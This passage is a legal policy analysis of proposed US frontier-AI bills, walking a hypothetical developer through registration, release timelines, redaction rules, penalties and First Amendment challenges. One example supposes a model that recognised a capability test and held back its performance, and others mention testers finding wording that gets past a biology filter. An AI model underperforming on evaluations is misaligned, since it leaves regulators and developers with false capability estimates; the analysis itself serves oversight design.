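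The registry is supposed to list models "that are available to the public", but companies must register them before release. If NIST published entries as soon as they arrived, competitors could learn of a launch in advance, so companies would have a good reason to register at the last minute. NIST could avoid this by keeping new entries confidential until release.

It is also unclear when a limited release triggers the duties. If Example AI sold early access to one bank in January, it would probably have introduced the model into commerce, even though the public could not use it until March. The company would then have to register in January and give the NSA access at least 21 days before the sale. King & Spalding recommends that developers near the threshold schedule time for federal access before launch and be ready to document why they think a model is or is not covered.

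### The report at release

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has the most detailed list. Besides the risk assessments, the transparency report must include seven descriptive items, which Example AI might complete as follows:

| Item | Example AI's report |
|---|---|
| A way for individuals to contact the developer | A form on the company's website |
| Release date | 1 March 2027 |
| Supported languages | English, Spanish and 40 others |
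| Kinds of output | Text and images |
| Intended use | General assistance, programming and research |
| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions | Adults only; no weapons work; no fine-tuning |
| Substantial modifications | None, because the model is new |

Most of this information would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The restrictions are the most useful item for judging risk, but the report has to cover only those that apply generally. If Example AI let one drug company use the model with a weaker biology filter, the report might not include that exception. It also does not have to include the expected number of users, the countries where the model will be available or the names of customers.

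A developer would have to publish another report if it made a substantial modification. The bill defines this as a significant deployment change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding a feature. If Example AI let customers fine-tune the model from May, it would probably owe a second report, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Many updates are harder to classify, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write criteria for them.

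The developer may publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials might see it no earlier than customers do. The exception for confidential deployments could give officials more time. Suppose Example AI gave the model to banks and hospitals on 1 February, under secrecy terms meant to let them strengthen their defences. It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by that day but could delay publication until 1 March. The exception applies only to secrecy for security reasons, so a company that wanted to hide a preview from competitors would have to publish straight away. It has no time limit, so a developer that supplied a model only under such terms might never have to publish a report on it.

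The Under Secretary could not delay a release to study the report. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order before or after release, but only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

Trahan's revisions of 19 November would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. This would partly meet Fathom's request for earlier intervention. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unavailable ten days later. It is therefore not yet clear whether officials could use this power to delay a release.

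### A release on 1 March 2027

If all three bills were fully in force, Example AI would face these dates:

| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | S.5616 | Last day for the office to accept a notice if a 90-day review is to end before release |
| 1 February 2027 | FRONTIER Act | Confidential report due, if banks and hospitals receive the model early |
| 8 February | S.5061 | Last day to give the NSA access |
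| 28 February | S.5616 | Last day of the review |
| 1 March | S.5061 | Registration due before the model goes on sale |
| 1 March | FRONTIER Act | Public report due at or before release |
| 5 March | S.5616 | Last day for the office to send its result |

The last row means that Example AI could wait for the full 90 days, release the model on 1 March and learn four days later that the Under Secretary had prohibited it. To be sure of an answer by 28 February, it would need the office to accept its notice by 26 November. If officials took three weeks to check the notice first, the company would have to send it by 5 November.

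Example AI's test results might not be ready by its planned launch date. If the company finished the government's evaluation on 10 December and the office accepted its notice the same day, the review could run until 9 March and the result could arrive on 14 March. The company would have to postpone the launch or risk going ahead without the result. If the Under Secretary prohibited the model on 14 March and Example AI immediately asked for a second review, the second decision could come as late as 16 June.

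These are maximum periods, and an efficient office might clear a simple case in a week. The office might also decide not to open a review. The bill sets no deadline for that decision and does not require the office to tell the developer, so a company that had heard nothing after a month would not know whether its model was under review.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. S.5616 defines deploying a model as providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Example AI could therefore let thousands of its employees use the model without sending a notice, and the same is true under S.5061.

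The AI Kill Switch Act might also not cover internal models. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so by this description the bill might not cover a similar breach.

The FRONTIER Act goes much further. It would require large developers to register, write a framework and send risk summaries even for models they use only internally. For very large developers, the licensed verifier's assessments would also cover internal use, and the Secretary's emergency orders could restrict it.

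The public would learn much less. If Example AI finished its model in December 2026 and kept it for its own engineers, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and its registry entry would not mention the model. The laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no revenue would have none of a large developer's duties. Unless a critical safety incident occurred, it could use a frontier model internally for years without filing anything, so even officials might not know about the model.

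The boundary between internal use and deployment is also uncertain. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a "third party" but does not specify whether an affiliate counts as one. A conglomerate might argue that it could share a model among subsidiaries with 100,000 employees without deploying it. Under S.5616, sharing it with a separate subsidiary might well have counted as providing access outside the developer's custody.

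Under S.5616, sending a model to an independent laboratory for safety tests could have counted as deployment, because the bill has no exemption for access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Example AI would then have had to run the government's evaluation and notify the Under Secretary before outsiders could test the model, which would discourage early testing. The House bill avoids this by exempting such access, but a developer might try to stretch the exemption to cover a large customer trial. That would be difficult if the customers were paying for the model and using it for ordinary work.

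### Weights that nobody can recall

An open-weight release lets anyone download a model and run it on their own computers. Researchers can study it closely and small companies can adapt it cheaply, but the developer cannot take it back. To address this, the 2024 framework reserved open-source licences for low-risk models.

S.5616 expressly includes open-source releases in its definition of deployment, but a prohibition could arrive too late to stop copies from spreading. If Example AI published its weights on 1 March and received a prohibition on 14 March, it would have to remove its own copy. Other websites could probably keep sharing their copies, because the bill defines deployment as an action by a developer of the model. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy would count as a developer, but the office would first have to find that person.

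The enforcement clause in S.5061 fits open weights even less well. A company that had failed to give the NSA access in time could avoid a penalty by providing it and withdrawing the model from commerce within seven days of a warning. A company that had published the weights could not withdraw them, so it might be unable to correct its mistake. The daily fine applies while a model "controlled by that person" remains available, and the company could argue that it no longer controlled the downloaded copies and that the fine had therefore stopped.

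Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already on sale would normally require a new transparency report. If Example AI sold access from 1 March and published the weights on 1 June, it could publish the second report that same day. An emergency order issued after that would bind Example AI, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights and worked independently.

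The results for internal models and open weights differ considerably:

| Proposal | Used only inside the company | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Training, weights and test reports | The same reports; no release notice |
| April 2024 framework | Notice before training; no release licence | Licence required before release |
| S.5616 | No release notice | Notice and findings; prohibition may come too late |
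| S.2938 | Materials on request | Testing programme before release, with no need to pass |
| June 2026 draft | Reports on internal risks, with no set schedule | Transparency report |
| S.5061 | None | NSA access and registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration and risk summaries for large developers | Transparency report |

A waiting period is easiest to justify for open weights, because officials can do little about a problem they find after release. A rule could impose the wait on those releases alone and let companies offer the models through their own servers in the meantime. Example AI would be delayed by about two weeks if the office accepted its notice on 10 December, but a developer that finished testing a week before launch could be delayed by three months. That would be a heavy burden on a company whose model was harmless, particularly if competitors could release closed models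 immediately. A shorter first review, extended only if the test findings were worrying, would reduce the burden and still give officials a chance to stop a dangerous release.

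## Who could read the filings, and what happened if they were false

Suppose Example AI's testers find a wording that gets requests past the biology filter. An official who reads this in a confidential filing can ask when the company will fix it. If the company publishes the same filing, a rival can learn how its testers work and a terrorist can copy the wording. Congress therefore has to decide whether to require each item and also who may read it, which several drafts leave partly open.

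### Answers for the government alone

The companies that answered the Commerce Department's January 2024 survey had the strongest protection against disclosure. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) bars officials from publishing or disclosing an answer if the company requests confidential treatment or the president considers it confidential. The president can lift the ban by determining that withholding the answer is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum penalty as for a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

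The rule proposed in September 2024 would have treated every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asked for this. In its Federal Register notice, the department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

S.5616, a U.S. Senate bill, offered developers less protection for confidential information. It gave its review office a year from enactment to set up procedures for protecting "proprietary or sensitive information", but did not specify what the procedures should contain or create a penalty for officials who leaked such information. It also did not require the office to publish any notice or test result. The office's annual report to Congress would have included the number of reviews and their outcomes, so readers might have learned that officials had prohibited a model, but not which one.

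General law would have covered some of what the proposals left out. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### Publication and redaction in the FRONTIER Act

Under the House bill, the Under Secretary would publish a list of the large developers that had filed a disclosure statement, "excluding the contact information". It is unclear whether the list would include their owners. The bill would not need to exclude contact details from a list of company names, so the sponsors may intend to publish the rest of each statement. If so, anyone could see that Example AI's founder and a former investor had each held at least 5 percent of the company.

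Developers could redact their published frameworks, transparency reports and audit reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For each redaction, they would have to describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it. They would also have to keep the removed text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Example AI could therefore publish that its testers had defeated the filter but black out the wording they used, explaining that the wording would help attackers.

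The developer could redact a transparency report without permission. The Under Secretary could write standards for justifying redactions, but the bill has no procedure for challenging them. The bill has stricter rules for redactions in the reports of licensed verifiers. Those redactions must be "reasonably necessary", and if the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considered one too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. There is no obvious reason for the difference, and the bill could easily apply the stricter rules to transparency reports too.

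The clauses on audit reports conflict. One gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, even on request, while the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send an unredacted one. The general rule makes more sense, since an official cannot judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

The bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA, but not incident reports, summaries of internal risks or unredacted transparency reports. Officials could probably withhold much of the information in those documents under FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information. That exemption clearly covers trade secrets, but it might not cover a dangerous laboratory method with no commercial value.

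### What state attorneys general would see

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports. The opt-in would cover everything that arrives through the same reporting channels, so the attorneys general would apparently also receive large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. They could sue developers for violating the reporting duties.

Sharing a report also creates more places it could leak from. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to federal staff with "a specific need to know", and could make rules for sending reports to states securely. But the bill does not restrict what a state may do with a report it receives. FOIA does not apply to state governments, which have their own public-records laws. S.5061, by contrast, exempts its voluntary incident reports from state, local and tribal disclosure laws as well as federal ones.

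The public would learn much less about incidents under the House bill. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office had reviewed. Anonymity would be hard to preserve in such a small industry. If the report included one loss-of-control incident in a year when newspapers had covered only one, readers would know which company was involved.

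### Whether Warner's registry is public

S.5061 would have NIST establish "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", but it does not plainly require NIST to publish the registry. The verb "are" is plural, so "available to the public" describes the models, not the registry. King & Spalding nevertheless call it "a public registry".

Other provisions support the narrower reading. The next section of the U.S. Senate bill would require NIST to create a "publicly accessible database" of incidents, so the drafters knew how to require publication when they wanted it. According to King & Spalding, Warner's companion bill on data centres, S.5054, would require two federal agencies to publish the centres' reports on their websites every year.

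NIST could still publish the registry, since its director would have broad power to make rules for it. Members of the public could also request entries under FOIA, and NIST would have little reason to withhold the name of a product already on sale. If NIST required sensitive technical details, it could withhold those and release the rest. A short provision in the bill would settle whether the registry is public.

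| Filing | Public | Federal officials | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 survey | No, unless the president lifts the ban | Full answers | No provision |
| S.5616 notice and findings | No duty to publish | Full filing | No provision |
| S.5061 registry entry | Unclear | Full entry | No provision |
| S.5061 voluntary incident report | Anonymised database entry | Full report | No provision |
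| FRONTIER Act disclosure statement | Company name; perhaps owners | Full statement | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | Redacted copy | Unredacted copy | Redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act incident report | At most, aggregated information | Full report | Full report, after opting in |

### Penalties for not filing

Under S.5616, the Under Secretary would have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day on anyone who failed to comply with a duty, including model developers, data centre owners and chip sellers. The bill's prison sentence for deploying a prohibited model would not have applied to failing to file a notice.

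The FRONTIER Act would allow larger penalties for reporting violations than for registry violations. A developer that violated the reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that operated without a current disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day. Example AI could therefore owe up to $10 million for publishing its transparency report ten days late, but would owe $100,000 for registering ten days late.

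Failing to register for a year would cost Example AI $3.65 million, or about half a day's revenue. The fine alone would do little to deter a company that wanted to hide its owners. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and violating it would have much more serious consequences.

A prosecutor could argue that violating the registration clause carries both the $10,000 penalty and the penalty of up to $1 million, because the clause is part of the section that the larger penalty covers. A court would probably apply only the $10,000 penalty, since the sponsors would have had little reason to write it otherwise.

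Under S.5061, a developer that breaches the access duty faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that follows testing. Suppose Example AI released its model on 1 March without giving access, gave access on 5 April, and received the guidance on 26 April, keeping the model on sale throughout. The fine could cover all 56 days, or at least $5.6 million, even though the company spent the last three weeks waiting for the NSA. There is no such fine for failing to register, but the Attorney General must enforce the whole section and could perhaps ask a court to order the company to register.

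| Measure | Failure to comply | Rule on false filings |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, if wilful | No separate rule |
| S.5616 | Up to $1 million a day | No separate rule |
| S.2938 | At least $1 million a day | No separate rule |
| S.5061, access | At least $100,000 a day | No separate rule |
| S.5061, registration | No specific fine | No separate rule |
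| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Knowing falsehoods, with a good-faith exception |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day | Any false information |

### False statements and good faith

A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison in most cases. It could cover a false notice under S.5616 or a false attestation to Warner's registry. It applies less clearly to a report that a company posts on its own website.

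Under the FRONTIER Act's rule for transparency reports, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression about any subject the report must cover. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

At first sight, the exception seems unnecessary, because a company that believes a statement is true does not knowingly make a false one. Three versions of Example AI's report show where it might matter:

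- The company reports that people using the unfiltered model scored 36 percent. Nobody there realises that the model recognised the test and held back. The company has not knowingly misled anyone, so it does not need the exception.
- The company reports 36 percent although its researchers have established that the true figure is 54 percent. It cannot claim good faith.
- The company reports only the 33 percent it measured with the filter on and labels the figure correctly. It knows that some readers will take this as the model's full ability, but its lawyers have concluded that the bill requires nothing more. The exception might protect it.

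The last case is likely to be the most common. A court would have to decide whether the omission was reasonable, which could depend on how prominently the company mentioned the filter. The Under Secretary could reduce the uncertainty by requiring companies to report scores with and without safeguards.

A company could be penalized for false information in a disclosure statement even if it did not know the information was false and had acted in good faith. If an investor lied to Example AI about who owned the company's shares, Example AI could owe $10,000 a day for repeating the lie, but it would owe nothing for an honest and reasonable mistake about whether its model could help make a biological weapon. Strict liability is easier to defend for an address than for an owner's identity, which the company may be unable to verify.

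Very large developers would face a broader rule when responding to verifiers' reports. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission, and the bill does not require the government to prove that the company knew about it. King & Spalding report that S.5054 would cap penalties for data centres at $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. The FRONTIER Act could adopt a similar scale for registration, with a small penalty for mistakes and a much larger one for lies.

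### The case for publishing

The argument for making filings public depends on five premises:

1. A frontier model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer, so they have an interest in knowing how dangerous it is.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence, and outsiders cannot cheaply reproduce it.
3. An agency may lack the staff to check every filing, or may have political reasons to overlook a problem.
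4. Researchers, competitors and journalists would find some of the errors that officials missed.
5. Developers can remove the details that would do harm if published.

If all five hold, Congress should make filings public by default and allow redactions.

The weakest assumptions are that outsiders can check the filings and that companies will redact no more than they need to. The FRONTIER Act requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", but if Example AI writes only that its model fell below the company's own threshold, outsiders have almost nothing to verify. For transparency reports, the bill lets companies decide how much they need to redact.

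Companies may also be more candid in private. An engineer writing to an official might admit that nobody understands why a safeguard failed, while the company's lawyers would review a public version first. This is a good reason to keep incident reports confidential while the company is still investigating, but a weaker reason to keep test results confidential once customers are using the model.

### Trade secrets and help to attackers

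Publishing a trade secret destroys it. If Example AI had spent $200 million finding a better mixture of training data, a rival could copy it from a public filing without paying for the research. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets in data submitted to a federal agency can be property under the Constitution, so a government that publishes them after promising confidentiality may owe compensation.

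The risk of revealing trade secrets depends on what must be disclosed. A typical transparency report under the FRONTIER Act would contain few trade secrets, and the company could redact those. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act poses a greater risk because it would require a public account of training data. Disclosing broad categories, such as books or computer code, would reveal much less than disclosing the names and proportions of individual collections.

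Avoiding help to attackers is harder, because even a justified redaction can reveal something. If Example AI notes that it has removed "a method of defeating the biology filter", attackers learn that a method exists. The company could describe the redaction more vaguely, but that would make the redaction harder for readers to judge. Publishing the filter's overall failure rate would let outsiders compare companies without showing anyone how to defeat the filter.

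Redacted text can also become safe to publish. Wording that defeats a filter in March may be harmless by September if the company has replaced the filter. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to restore redacted text when this happens. Requiring them to review redactions every year would eventually give researchers useful material with little risk to security.

### Compelled speech

Companies could also argue that mandatory publication violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. A developer might say that courts should apply a demanding test because a report on catastrophic risk contains contested opinions. It might then say that the law fails this test because a confidential filing would give officials the same information while interfering less with the developer's speech.

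Courts are more lenient about requirements to disclose ordinary business facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising about a business's services, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Court refused to apply that standard in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services that included abortion.

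Two 2024 appeals court rulings on California internet laws help the companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about reports on how online services might expose children to harmful material. The court held that the First Amendment could apply to those reports even though they would be confidential.

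In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, even though the filings were meant to be confidential. The case concerned freedom of association, but it also illustrates the risk of leaks, because California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the filings online.

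Courts have reached different results on state AI laws. In August 2025, a federal judge in California struck down a state law on deceptive AI-generated election material, which included a labelling rule for satire. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued.

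The xAI ruling is the closer comparison because AB 2013 covers a developer's description of its own product, while the election law restricted political expression. But the xAI ruling was a preliminary decision by a trial court, and other courts need not follow it. Congress might end the dispute before the courts do. According to Saxena, Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the state laws that the wider House package would preempt.

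Under these precedents, a company would have little chance of overturning a duty to disclose its name, its address or a model's release date. Test scores are also facts, although a court might want evidence that the test measures something real. The risk assessments in the FRONTIER Act are easier to challenge because they require judgement. Supporters could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, which are much less political than hate speech. They could also argue that a confidential filing would not inform customers.

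The duty to publish a verifier's report may be the most vulnerable, because a company would have to post someone else's criticism on its own website. The Under Secretary would already receive the full report and could publish the redacted version instead. Readers would get the same information without the company having to publish an opinion it disputed.
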